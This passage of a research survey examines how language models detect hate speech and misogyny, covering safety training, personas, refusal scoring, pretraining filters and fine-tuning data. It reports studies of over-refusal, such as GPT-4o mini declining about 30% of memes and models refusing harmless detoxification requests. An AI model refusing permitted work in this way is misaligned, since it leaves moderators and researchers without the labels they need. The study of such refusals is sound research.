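Wang and Song tested four models, all from Chinese developers, and suggest testing models from Western companies in later work. The evidence on American systems is older or less direct. GPT-3.5 showed a clear gap on HateCheck, and Llama Guard 3 scored sentences about women lower than the same sentences about most other groups. Fasching and Lelkes found a slightly lower average score for hostility based on gender, but their average covers seven systems, some of them not American, and doesn't separate women from other gender groups. None of these results shows whether the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models have a gap. The test needs fewer than 3,000 short sentences per model, so a website could run it on whichever model it plans to use.

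It should also run the test in its users' languages, and *Multilingual HateCheck* is a starting point. Many languages mark gender on nouns and adjectives, so a swap can change several words and the grammar would need checking.

Implied sexism is harder to test because much of it makes sense only when aimed at women. The remark about lowering standards to hire more women loses much of its meaning when it names Muslims, and a joke about kitchens loses nearly all of it, so an identity-swap test can't include them. Researchers could instead ask people to rate how clearly real posts express contempt for their targets, then compare how often a model misses equally rated posts about different groups. That would be less exact than changing a single word, because raters may see contempt for women as milder.

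## What safety training does to detection

The gaps between groups may come partly from safety training, the later stage in which a model learns to refuse or soften harmful answers. Developers give the model harmful requests paired with the replies they want, or reward it for replies that people prefer. This training can require little data. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes RealSafe-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model whose safety training consisted of about 15,000 examples, roughly two thirds of them openly harmful requests.

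Developers use safety training to control what a model writes. As a side effect, it could make the model better or worse at labeling other people's posts.

### Two hypotheses

According to the knowledge hypothesis, safety training teaches a model what hate is. To refuse a request for a speech about why women shouldn't vote, the model has to recognise the contempt in the request, and it can use the same knowledge when it labels a post.

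On the other view, safety training teaches a model to react to particular words. Harmful requests often contain slurs and the names of groups, so a model can learn to refuse most of them by reacting to those words, and it will then do so wherever they appear. Zhang and colleagues raised a similar concern when they asked whether "exaggerated safety" carries over into hate speech detection. They found many false positives, but they had no versions of the same models without safety training for comparison.

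| | Knowledge hypothesis | Reflex hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts with slurs | Fewer misses | Fewer misses, or refusals |
| Implicit hate in ordinary words | Fewer misses | Little change |
| Harmless posts that name a group or quote a slur | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
| Refusals to label a post | Few | Many, mostly on posts with sensitive words |

Posts with slurs therefore do little to distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict that the model will catch more of them. Implicit hate and harmless posts that resemble hate speech are much more informative.

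Both hypotheses could also be partly true. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model represents how harmful an instruction is separately from whether to refuse it. Pushing a model's internal state towards "harmful" could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it towards refusal tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the harm. The experiments used instructions to a chat model, not posts to label, but the finding suggests that a model can recognise hate and still decline to label it.

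### Censored and uncensored models

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared "censored" models, which have had heavy safety training, with "uncensored" models, which have had little. Both kinds labelled explicit and implicit hate speech under prompts that told them to answer as someone with particular political views (a political persona). The censored models reached a "strict accuracy" of 69.0% and the uncensored models 64.1%.

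This result counts against the view, held by some, that uncensored models judge hate more objectively because nobody has trained them to be cautious. It is weaker evidence for the knowledge hypothesis, because accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, and a reflexive reaction to sensitive words would also raise accuracy on any test where hateful posts contain more of those words than harmless ones. The censored models were more accurate but still did not grasp subtle posts well. Both kinds of model failed badly on irony, were overconfident, and varied widely in performance between target groups.

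The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In the preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported 78.7% for the censored models, a lead of 14.6 points, but in the later version the lead is 4.9 points. The uncensored models scored 64.1% in both versions, so the change affected only the censored models. The later abstract gives no reason for it. Possible explanations include a different set of censored models or a new rule for scoring refusals, which would barely affect uncensored models because they seldom refuse.

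The conclusions changed along with the number. The preprint described safety alignment (the result of safety training) as "a strong ideological anchor", treating it as the cause of the censored models' behaviour. The 2026 version says only that higher accuracy is associated with greater resistance to personas, and it recommends interpreting the differences as effects of "censorship-as-deployed rather than safety alignment in isolation".

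Two deployed models can differ in size, pretraining text, how well they follow instructions, and any hidden instructions or filters that a company has added. Whatever made a model uncensored may also have damaged skills unrelated to safety. Any of these could produce a five-point gap.

In an older test, *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024) had eight models separate implicitly sexist posts from harmless ones, using posts from EDOS. Their F-scores ranged from 0.53 for WizardLM to 0.88 for Mistral, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both at 0.76. When models differ this much, adding or removing one or two can easily change a group's average by several points.

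### Verdicts that shift with a political persona

Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that uncensored models changed their verdicts more readily to suit the assigned ideology. Jradi and colleagues found that demographic personas do little to bring a model's labels closer to human ones. Political personas, however, can change which posts a model flags.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They had six models take the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, while playing each of 200,000 invented characters. They then picked characters with extreme positions and had the models judge the same posts and memes while playing each one. The team picked 400 characters, according to the University of Queensland (2026), where they work. The text posts included a random 10,000 from the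 dataset that Yoder and colleagues had sorted by target group.

Overall accuracy barely changed, but characters with different politics differed in how readily they called content harmful. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, half are hateful. One character flags 400 of the hateful posts and 100 of the harmless ones, while another flags 450 and 150. Both are right about 800 posts, or 80%, so a website operator who checked only accuracy would see no difference between the two prompts. But the first character misses 20% of the hateful posts and the second misses 10%, while the second wrongly flags 50% more harmless posts.

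In another test on political material, the personas tended to defend their own side and play down harm directed at opposing views. Personas with similar politics also agreed with each other more, especially in the larger models. Size is therefore unlikely to explain why the censored models resisted personas, since being larger should have made them follow the assigned politics more closely.

Other features of a prompt can shift a verdict, so a persona study has to separate the persona's effect from that of the wording. Debevc and colleagues varied the introductory context, the phrasing of the instruction, the length of the persona, its exact version and the target group together. They sampled 300 of the 6,000 possible combinations for each model and ideology. They chose these factors partly because earlier runs on the political questionnaire showed that instruction wording and personas mattered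 more than technical settings such as how much a model had been compressed.

Personas without any politics can have even larger effects. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, gave four small open models the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The test posts in their largest dataset were all either hateful or merely offensive. Qwen 2.5 7B gave different answers as an "ENFP" and as an "ESFP" on 63% of these posts, although the two types differ by only one letter. As an ESFP, the model always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", so it must have called every post hate speech. The 63% is therefore the share of posts that it judged not to be hate speech as an ENFP.

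People with these personality types differ much less. Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 293 students and staff, who judged 20 posts each. ESFPs called 67.5% of them hate speech and ENFPs more than 60%. That gap is under 8 points, compared with 63 for the model. With an average of 18 people per type, even the human gap may be noise. The persona seems to have pushed the model towards one answer without changing how it understood the posts.

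Many websites might describe the community a moderation model serves, even if few would assign the model a personality type such as ENFP. A prompt like "you moderate a forum for men going through divorce" is similar to a persona. If Selvaganapathy and Nasim are right, an uncensored model would be more likely than a censored one to adopt the forum's attitudes along with its rules. But a censored model's resistance to personas might also make it fail to apply a written policy that differs from its training, though their comparison of personas doesn't test this.

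### How to count a refusal

When a model refuses to label a post, the researcher has to decide how to handle the missing label. Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts. It labels 60 of the hateful posts correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses to label 30. It labels 80 of the harmless posts correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses to label 5.

| A refusal counts as | Hateful posts wrong | Harmless posts wrong | Accuracy |
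|---|---|---|---|
| An error | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| A verdict of "hateful" | 10% | 20% | 85% |
| A missing answer, left out of the score | 14% | 16% | 85% |

The same replies can produce different scores depending on how refusals are counted. Counting refusals as errors makes safety-trained models look worse, because they refuse more often. Counting them as detections credits those models with catching hate they may not have recognised. Leaving them out can inflate the score of a model that refuses the hardest posts and answers the easy ones. In the tests of implicit misogyny by Muti and colleagues, this choice alone determined whether asking Llama for an unstated assumption improved or worsened its English results.

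How refusals are counted could account for the whole change in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's figure. If the censored models refused about 12% of posts, and the preprint left those out while the later version counted them as errors, 78.7% would become 69.0%. This calculation doesn't show that the counting changed, and both versions call the measure "strict", which is some evidence against it. But a 12% refusal rate would not be unusual.

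The right way to score a refusal depends on what happens to a post that the model won't label. If a website publishes such posts, refusing to label a hateful one is a miss, while refusing to label a harmless one does no damage. If the website sends them to a moderator, refusals are neither right nor wrong, but they take up staff time. The safest practice is to report refusals as a separate outcome and let readers apply their own scoring rule. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes, gives one score for the questions a model answered and another for how often it refused. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, which grades text that models have written, labels refusals "not applicable".

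Models that researchers use as graders can also refuse. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether other models had complied with harmful requests. It declined to judge 34 of 800 cases (4.25%), which the researchers labelled by hand. A grader is unlikely to decline cases at random, so dropping them would have removed some of the material the study was about.

### Refusing to make hateful text harmless

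Detoxification means rewriting a hateful post in civil language. Some websites might want a model to do this, for example to show the writer a politer version before the post goes up. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models posts from three English datasets and the instruction "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning." The request is harmless, so every refusal is a false refusal.

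Mixtral refused 3.7% of the posts in the ParaDetox dataset but 32.5% of those in HateXplain. Across all the models, refusal rates ranged from 3.7% to 20.1% on ParaDetox and from 2.7% to 16.9% on Davidson, a set of tweets. HateXplain had the highest rates overall. These figures include partial refusals, in which the model rewrites the post but adds a moral lecture, so outright refusals were rarer. The models are mostly from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

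Im and colleagues think HateXplain triggers more refusals because its posts name more groups. Their other results give this some support. Within each dataset, models tended to refuse the more toxic posts, but the refused posts in HateXplain were less toxic than those in the other two datasets, so toxicity can't explain why HateXplain had the most refusals.

To compare target groups, they calculated a bias ratio:

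R = (group's share of refused posts) / (group's share of all posts)

If posts about religion make up 10% of a dataset and 15% of the refusals, R is 1.5. R also equals the group's refusal rate divided by the overall refusal rate. The last column of the table uses this to show what each group's refusal rate would be if models refused 10% of posts overall.

| Subject of the post | Mean ratio | Refusal rate if the average were 10% |
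|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 | 16.3% |
| Religion | 1.49 | 14.9% |
| Political ideology | 1.36 | 13.6% |
| Class, culture, sexual orientation, race | 1.16 to 1.30 | 11.6% to 13.0% |
| Disability | 0.99 | 9.9% |
| Body type | 0.96 | 9.6% |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 | 8.1% |

Models were least likely to refuse posts about gender and sex, which helps someone who wants a sexist post rewritten. But this is also consistent with their weak reaction to the word "women" in the identity-swap tests. Safety training could be one source of that weak reaction, if it teaches models a weaker reflex for gender than for nationality or religion.

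That interpretation needs caution because Im and colleagues didn't swap group names within the same sentence. Posts about religion in these datasets may be more vicious than posts about gender. Another model, Phi-4, assigned the subjects, and "gender and sex" isn't limited to women. Rewriting a hateful post also requires a model to produce text close to the original, while labelling it takes only one word, so a model might refuse to rewrite a post that it would label without trouble.

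Swearing seems to matter less. Only about 20% of the refused posts in HateXplain contained swear words, compared with about half in Davidson and 60% in ParaDetox. Whether swearing raised the risk of refusal depends on how common it was in each whole dataset, but most refusals in HateXplain must have had some other trigger. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that swearing strongly affected whether models labelled a sentence as hate.

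### Memes that GPT-4o mini refused to judge

Hateful memes are hard to detect for a filter that checks pictures and text separately, because the meaning can depend on both. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own but an insult over a picture of a skunk. Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, a dataset that includes harmless versions of hateful memes with either the picture or the text replaced. The prompt asked the model to examine the image, then the text, then the two together before deciding.

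Of the 487 memes with usable results, GPT-4o mini refused 144, or 30%. To find out why, Selvanayagam and Kurti resubmitted each refused image without the meme's text and asked for a neutral description. They attributed the original refusal to the image if the model refused again, and to the text if it didn't. Each accounted for 72 refusals. They conclude that separate filters for images and text block a meme before the model can consider the two together.

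Some of the refusals were plainly mistaken. The model wouldn't judge a harmless meme captioned "indians evolution after 15august1947", a reference to the date of India's independence, although it described the picture on its own. It also refused a popular image of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing and a photograph of Adolf Hitler. Both show recognisable people, so a rule about identifying real people could explain these two refusals as well as a hate filter could.

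The test is weaker evidence of how the system works. Selvanayagam and Kurti never sent the text alone, so when the model accepted the image, either the text or its combination with the image might have caused the original refusal. If the combination caused it, the model had weighed the two together after all. The second request also asked for a description instead of a verdict on hate, which may have made a refusal less likely. An outside observer also can't distinguish a refusal by a separate filter from one the model has learned to write. The 72 cases blamed on images are therefore more convincing than the 72 blamed on text.

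The scoring of refusals is a problem here too. The published table shows 113 hateful memes caught, 12 missed, 104 harmless memes flagged and 258 cleared. According to its title, it excludes refusals, but the numbers add up to 487, which is the 343 memes the model judged plus the 144 it refused. If the refusals were counted as hateful, they make up two thirds of all the flags and at least 31 of the 104 false alarms. If they were counted as not hateful, at most 12 of the 144 refused memes were really hateful. Selvanayagam and Kurti describe a model that flags too aggressively, but the table doesn't show how many of the false alarms were misjudgements and how many were refusals.

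Whatever caused the refusals, a website would need a person to review nearly a third of these memes. A dataset of ordinary memes might produce fewer refusals or more. But this study and the comparison of censored and uncensored models are both evidence about deployed products with all their safeguards, so neither can show what safety training alone does to a model's ability to detect hate.

### The experiment that would isolate the effect

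A fair test would start with two copies of one base model, which has only learned to predict text. Both would need the same instruction training, because a base model may not answer a labelling prompt sensibly. One copy would then train on safety examples and the other on an equal number of harmless examples, to keep the amount of training the same. Both would label the same set of implicitly hateful posts and harmless posts that resemble them, with refusals counted separately. If the posts included identity swaps, the test would also show whether safety training widens or narrows the gap for women.

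No published study appears to have compared models with and without safety training on implicit hate speech, but several have made parts of that comparison. *The Poison of Alignment* (Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues, 2023) trained models with and without safety-style answers in the instruction data, then tested them on general benchmarks, including reasoning and coding, rather than on hate speech. The models trained with the safety-style answers did 4% to 33% worse. If that still holds, safety training could weaken the inference needed to detect implicit hate, but developers' methods have changed a great deal since 2023.

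*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) is closer in subject. It tested base and instruction-trained models on detecting harmful messages in general. An instruction-trained version of IBM's Granite did best, with AUCs of 0.875 and 0.861 on two datasets. This result doesn't clearly support the knowledge hypothesis, because instruction training also teaches a model to answer the question it is asked, which would help it label anything.

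The most relevant comparison is *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models on 2,032 pairs of questions. The accompanying text settles the answer to both questions in a pair, but only one of them touches on a stereotype. For example, a passage might state that a woman, not a man, failed a maths exam. A model shows what the paper calls misfired alignment if it says it can't tell who failed but gets the matching question right. Every model did this, on 4.7% to 18.9% of the pairs, while the human participants never did. Adding safety-related cues to the prompt could make the problem much worse.

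Deng and colleagues traced the failures in open models to the later stages of processing, which suppressed the answer that the evidence supported. Comparing base models with their instruction-trained versions suggested that this suppression appears only after instruction training. Instruction training covers much more than safety, so the comparison doesn't show that the safety component causes the suppression, but the effect of safety cues in the prompt suggests that it does.

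This raises a possibility that neither hypothesis covers. If safety training makes a model reluctant to draw conclusions that involve a stereotype, it might miss posts whose hostility depends on one, such as the remark about lowering standards to hire more women. The model would then miss more implicit hate but fewer slurs. This is a guess, because Deng and colleagues didn't test hate speech, but the two-copy experiment could check it.

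The experiment should also vary the task it gives the model. *Redirected, Not Removed* found that safety-trained models such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini avoided stereotypes on tasks that looked like tests of bias but used them on tasks that didn't. Grok-4.1, which the study classes as less aligned, chose stereotypes throughout and seldom refused. A safety-trained model might likewise detect hostility when asked "Is this hateful?" but overlook it when summarising a thread of complaints.

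Researchers wouldn't have to train the models themselves. *Localizing Safety Alignment* used two pairs of open models that share an architecture but differ in safety training. One pair is RealSafe-R1 and the DeepSeek model it came from. Running both models in a pair on HateCheck and a sample of *Latent Hatred* would take only a few thousand short prompts per model. However, the model with less safety training may already have learned some caution from its original developer, so the comparison would show the effect of additional safety training and could understate the effect of having any at all.

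## What training data does to detection

A model learns most of what it knows about language before safety training, from pretraining text that is usually a vast collection of web pages. If developers have removed hateful pages from that collection, the model may have seen too little hate to recognise it later. A detector or guard model then trains on labelled examples, which can cause further failures if few of them contain attacks on women. A website can fairly cheaply train an existing model on more labelled examples, but it can't change the pretraining text.

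### How a pretraining filter works

The simplest pretraining filters check each document against a word list. The best-known list helped filter C4, a widely used collection of web pages, by removing every document that contained a listed word. The list would remove a clinic's page on safe sex but keep a polite essay arguing that women shouldn't vote. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) applied the list to an unfiltered version of C4 and removed 21% of it.

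Other filters score each document with a classifier and remove those above a threshold. Longpre and colleagues used Perspective API as the classifier and removed 5% of C4 at a threshold of 0.9 and 39% at 0.3. A classifier can consider more than single words, but Perspective missed most implied hate in the audit of moderation services. A filter based on it would probably leave a lot of that hate in the training text.

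Quality filters keep documents that resemble a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and remove the rest. They aren't designed to find hate speech, although developers may hope that low-quality pages are also the hateful ones.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) looked for descriptions of training-data filters in 55 technical reports on English language models. They found eight strategies, including lists of banned websites and selection by people. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a strategy. Other reports were too vague for anyone to reproduce the filter, and recent ones tended to disclose less than those from a few years earlier. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell which filter, if any, was applied to a particular model's training data.

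### Whose names the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on five samples of web pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They used software to find people's names and matched them to Wikidata, an open database that records gender and place of birth. An average sample had about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify. The table shows the percentage of these mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and from some ethnic minorities in Western ones.

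| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
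| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

They conclude that filters meant to remove harmful text systematically disadvantage women. The C4 list and two of the classifiers support this, removing mentions of women about two to four times as often as mentions of men. The difference is negligible for Perspective, and the Hatebase list removed slightly more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women.

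Filtering has little effect on women's share of mentions in the training text as a whole. Women made up 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 list, which removed the most text of the five filters aimed at harm. The OpenWebText filter raised women's share to 24.7% because it removed more mentions of men. (OpenWebText is a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up.) Stranisci and Hardmeier give this result little weight because quality filters are bad at removing harmful text. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. This is a good reason not to rely on it for safety, but it still changes how often women appear in the text a model learns from. Most of the imbalance predates any filtering, partly because Wikidata itself covers more men.

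The removed text suggests why women lose more mentions. Among Western women, the filters aimed at harm most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, although pornographic acting isn't one of their five most common occupations in the unfiltered samples. The C4 list's most frequent matches were sexual words. One of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, which is meant to find hate speech, was "married to".

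In June 2026, Stranisci, Hardmeier and three other researchers published a second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, which covered four filters and three guard models. They counted words for gender and nationality as well as people's names. The table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning men and women that each system flagged.

| System | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 47.3 | 61.4 |
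| Hatebase word list | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| FastText classifier from the Dolma dataset | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The rates are so high because the team calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. They don't measure how often the systems flag ordinary sentences about women. Suppose the filters flag 400 of 10,000 sentences about men and 200 of 10,000 about women, and a guard model then flags 80 of the 400 and 60 of the 200. Its rate is 20% for men and 30% for women, although it flagged more sentences about men. The published description of the sample also can't be quite right, because if at least one of the four filters had flagged every sentence, their rates would add up to at least 100%, but for men they add up to 77%.

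Subject matter could explain much of the gap here too. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central America, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1%. The C4 list seems to have flagged a batch of sexual adverts rather than the region's name. The audit didn't swap names within a sentence, so a filter that flagged sexual words regardless of gender could produce the same results. The audit is therefore compatible with the identity-swap tests, in which naming women tended to lower a sentence's score.

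Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes how audiences in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman who sang about sex. But the team chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the systems may do better on a random sample. The students' agreement beyond chance was only 0.46. The question also didn't quite match the guard models' purpose, since text that a chatbot shouldn't write may still be useful for training.

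The filters also missed hate. Of the sentences no filter flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 in its category for toxic text and harmful portrayals of groups, although the students' verdicts suggest that many of these may be harmless.

Both audits measure what filters remove, but neither trained a model on the remaining text, so they can't show what such a model would fail to detect. Removing pornography would reduce mentions of women, but it might do little harm to a model's ability to recognise an insult to women in an office or a parliament. It would probably matter more to lose the arguments in which people make such insults and object to them, which neither audit counted separately.

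### Training with and without toxic text

Longpre and colleagues pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4, including filtered ones. They then trained each model further on labelled examples from a hate speech dataset and tested it on other texts from that dataset. The table gives AUC in per cent. DynaHate consists of texts meant to fool classifiers, collected in several rounds.

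| Version of C4 | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 |
| Perspective scores above 0.9 removed | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 |
| Scores above 0.5 removed | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 |
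| C4 word list applied | 79% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 |

Stricter filtering generally made detection worse. It also made the models much less likely to write toxic text, which is why developers filter. The loss in detection varied widely between tests. The strictest filter lowered the score by 8.6 points on the last round of DynaHate but by only 0.9 on ToxiGen, which consists mostly of implicit hate. The small drop on ToxiGen would make sense if Perspective had left most implied hate in the training text. ToxiGen may also be easy to learn from labelled examples, because one language model wrote all of its statements.

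Small differences in the table could be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues report 93.1 for unfiltered C4 on Social Bias Frames in their separate quality-filter results, compared with 91.2 here. The 93.2 in the top row is therefore weak support for their advice to remove the *least* toxic documents when training a model to detect toxicity. The 8.6-point drop is much too large to attribute to chance.

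The strictest filter also left the model with 39% less text, which might have hurt detection whatever the text contained. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 slightly improved average detection. A better control is to remove the same amount of harmless text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports using this control on a small training corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences reduced the model's bias significantly, and dropping an equal number of harmless ones reduced it less. The experiment measured bias rather than detection, but the same control would work for detection.

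The labelled examples in Longpre and colleagues' experiment may have made up for much of what the models had missed in pretraining. A prompted classifier isn't trained on such examples. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of pretraining data more directly by prompting models, with four worked examples, to answer "yes" or "no" about ToxiGen statements. The models were versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, trained on the same clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. Detection improved steadily as the 4chan share rose from 0% to 25% in five-point steps.

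Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. In the numbers that a model computes as it reads a text, a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j other than i

Here v(i) is a vector of length 1 in the concept's direction. If the direction for toxicity were at right angles to all the others, its entanglement would be 0. If it were at 60 degrees to the direction for "mentions a religion" and further from the rest, its entanglement would be 0.5, and the model would represent a text that mentioned a religion as somewhat toxic. In experiments with tiny artificial models, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples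 of it reduced its entanglement.

To look for the same effect in Olmo, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal numbers from each of its 384 attention heads (components that combine information from different words). If a probe can separate toxic from harmless statements, the model must contain information that distinguishes them. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text in its training data were more accurate, but only by about one percentage point on average. More usefully, that model had more heads whose probes were very accurate.

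The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's direction for toxicity. The list for the model trained only on clean text includes "hate" and "fool", but also "Gay". The list for the 4chan model has more insults, such as "stupid", and also includes "Jew" and "Jews". Most of the tokens are meaningless fragments, so the evidence is weak, but training on abusive text apparently didn't stop the model from linking toxicity with the names of groups. Neither list has a word for women, which fits the weak reaction to "women" in other systems.

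The 4chan text made the model more toxic before further training, as expected, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. On ToxiGen prompts, the model with 10% 4chan text averaged a toxicity score of 49.5 out of 100, compared with 41.4 for the clean model. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, the 4chan model scored 27.5 and the clean model 38.9. The effect of later training may therefore depend on what the pretraining filter left in, which is another reason comparisons of censored and uncensored models are hard to interpret.

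### Hateful text or just more informal text

Besides hate speech, adding 4chan to C4 adds slang, short posts, arguments between strangers and more text overall, any of which could improve detection. Li and colleagues didn't train a model with the same amount of harmless forum text added, so their experiment can't separate the effect of hate speech from the effect of forum text in general.

Gokhale, Kane and colleagues (2022) made that comparison for Hindi and Marathi in *Spread Love Not Hate*. They collected about 40 million tweets in each language and used existing classifiers to pick out the million most hateful and the million least hateful. They gave copies of a BERT model extra training on the most hateful tweets, the least hateful or a random million, then trained each copy on labelled hate speech. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent, averaged over five runs.

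| Test set | No extra tweets | Hateful tweets | Least hateful tweets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi, MahaHate, two classes | 89.75 | 89.47 | 89.57 | 89.52 |
| Marathi, MahaHate, four classes | 79.55 | 78.49 | 78.88 | 79.15 |
| Marathi, HASOC | 86.76 | 87.53 | 86.52 | 86.71 |
| Hindi, HASOC | 75.99 | 73.98 | 74.60 | 75.39 |
| Hindi, CONSTRAINT | 46.49 | 45.18 | 48.81 | 46.12 |

Training on the hateful tweets gave the best result in the table on only one of the five test sets. On the other four, the model did worse than it had without any extra tweets. Training on all 40 million tweets beat every column in the table on all five test sets, so more text from the same platform helped, whether or not it was hateful.

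English results suggest the same. HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on posts from offensive Reddit forums, detected abuse better than ordinary BERT. But Gokhale and colleagues point out that its makers didn't compare it with a version trained on harmless posts. *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) found that BERTweet, trained on ordinary tweets, did better than HateBERT, perhaps because most hate speech datasets consist of tweets or similar short texts.

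These findings are compatible with the results for C4, because removing nearly all toxic text from a model's training could damage detection even if adding a million hateful tweets to a model that has already seen some has no effect. The models in all these experiments are tiny by current standards. A leading model in 2026 is trained on so much text that a lot of hate probably gets through any filter, and nobody outside the companies can check.

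None of these experiments reports results separately for hate against women, so they don't show whether pretraining filters cause the gap between women and other groups. Running an identity-swap test on models such as those of Longpre and colleagues would be a way to find out, and it would take little compute because the models are already pretrained.

### From general hate labels to misogyny

Gajewska (2026), *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, provides more direct evidence that labelled examples matter for detecting misogyny. The paper tested whether models trained to detect harmful language in general could also detect misogyny. Its dataset has 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. Of these, 377 are labelled as misogyny, 44 as gender stereotyping and 446 as neutral.

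GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 labelled every comment, and an expert decided the cases on which they disagreed. To check the models, an expert also labelled 100 random comments without seeing their answers. GPT-5.5 matched the expert on 79% of these and Grok on 73%, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.60 and 0.53. This is respectable for such a subjective task, but if both models mislabelled an insult to women as a personal remark, no expert reviewed the comment and the wrong label stayed in the dataset. A classifier trained on these labels would learn the same mistake, and testing it against them would count the mistake as correct.

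The labels are also hard to tell apart. The published example of stereotyping is a proverb-like insult saying that a peasant woman can leave the barn but the barn will never leave her. It uses a feminine noun, but the stereotype is about country people.

For general harmful language, Gajewska used BAN-PL, a collection of posts from the Polish site Wykop that includes content removed by its moderators. Gajewska trained two ordinary language models, Polish BERT and HerBERT, on either 800 of these posts or the misogyny comments. Two guard models, HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, had already been trained on safety data and got no further training. The table gives macro-F1 on both test sets. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, assuming that the 174 test comments have the same mix of labels as the full dataset and that stereotyping counts as misogyny.

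| Model and training data | F1, general harm | F1, misogyny | Misogyny missed | Neutral comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT, general harm | 0.875 | 0.568 | 58% | 27% |
| HerBERT, general harm | 0.830 | 0.507 | 28% | 66% |
| HerBERT-Guard, safety data | 0.749 | 0.686 | 51% | 10% |
| Bielik-Guard, safety data | 0.875 | 0.632 | 59% | 11% |
| Polish BERT, misogyny | – | 0.753 | 24% | 26% |
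| HerBERT, misogyny | – | 0.760 | 35% | 12% |

A good score on general harm didn't guarantee a good score on misogyny. Polish BERT and Bielik-Guard detected general harm equally well, but both missed more than half of the misogyny. After training on several hundred relevant comments, Polish BERT missed only about a quarter.

Gajewska concludes that the guard models transferred better because their training covered a broader and more detailed range of harms. HerBERT-Guard's training data included a hate category, and Bielik-Guard's included a hate and aggression category that covers gender discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the error rates suggest that the guard models' higher F1 came mostly from flagging fewer neutral comments. HerBERT-Guard missed about half of the misogyny, considerably more than HerBERT missed after training on general harm, though HerBERT also flagged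 two thirds of the neutral comments.

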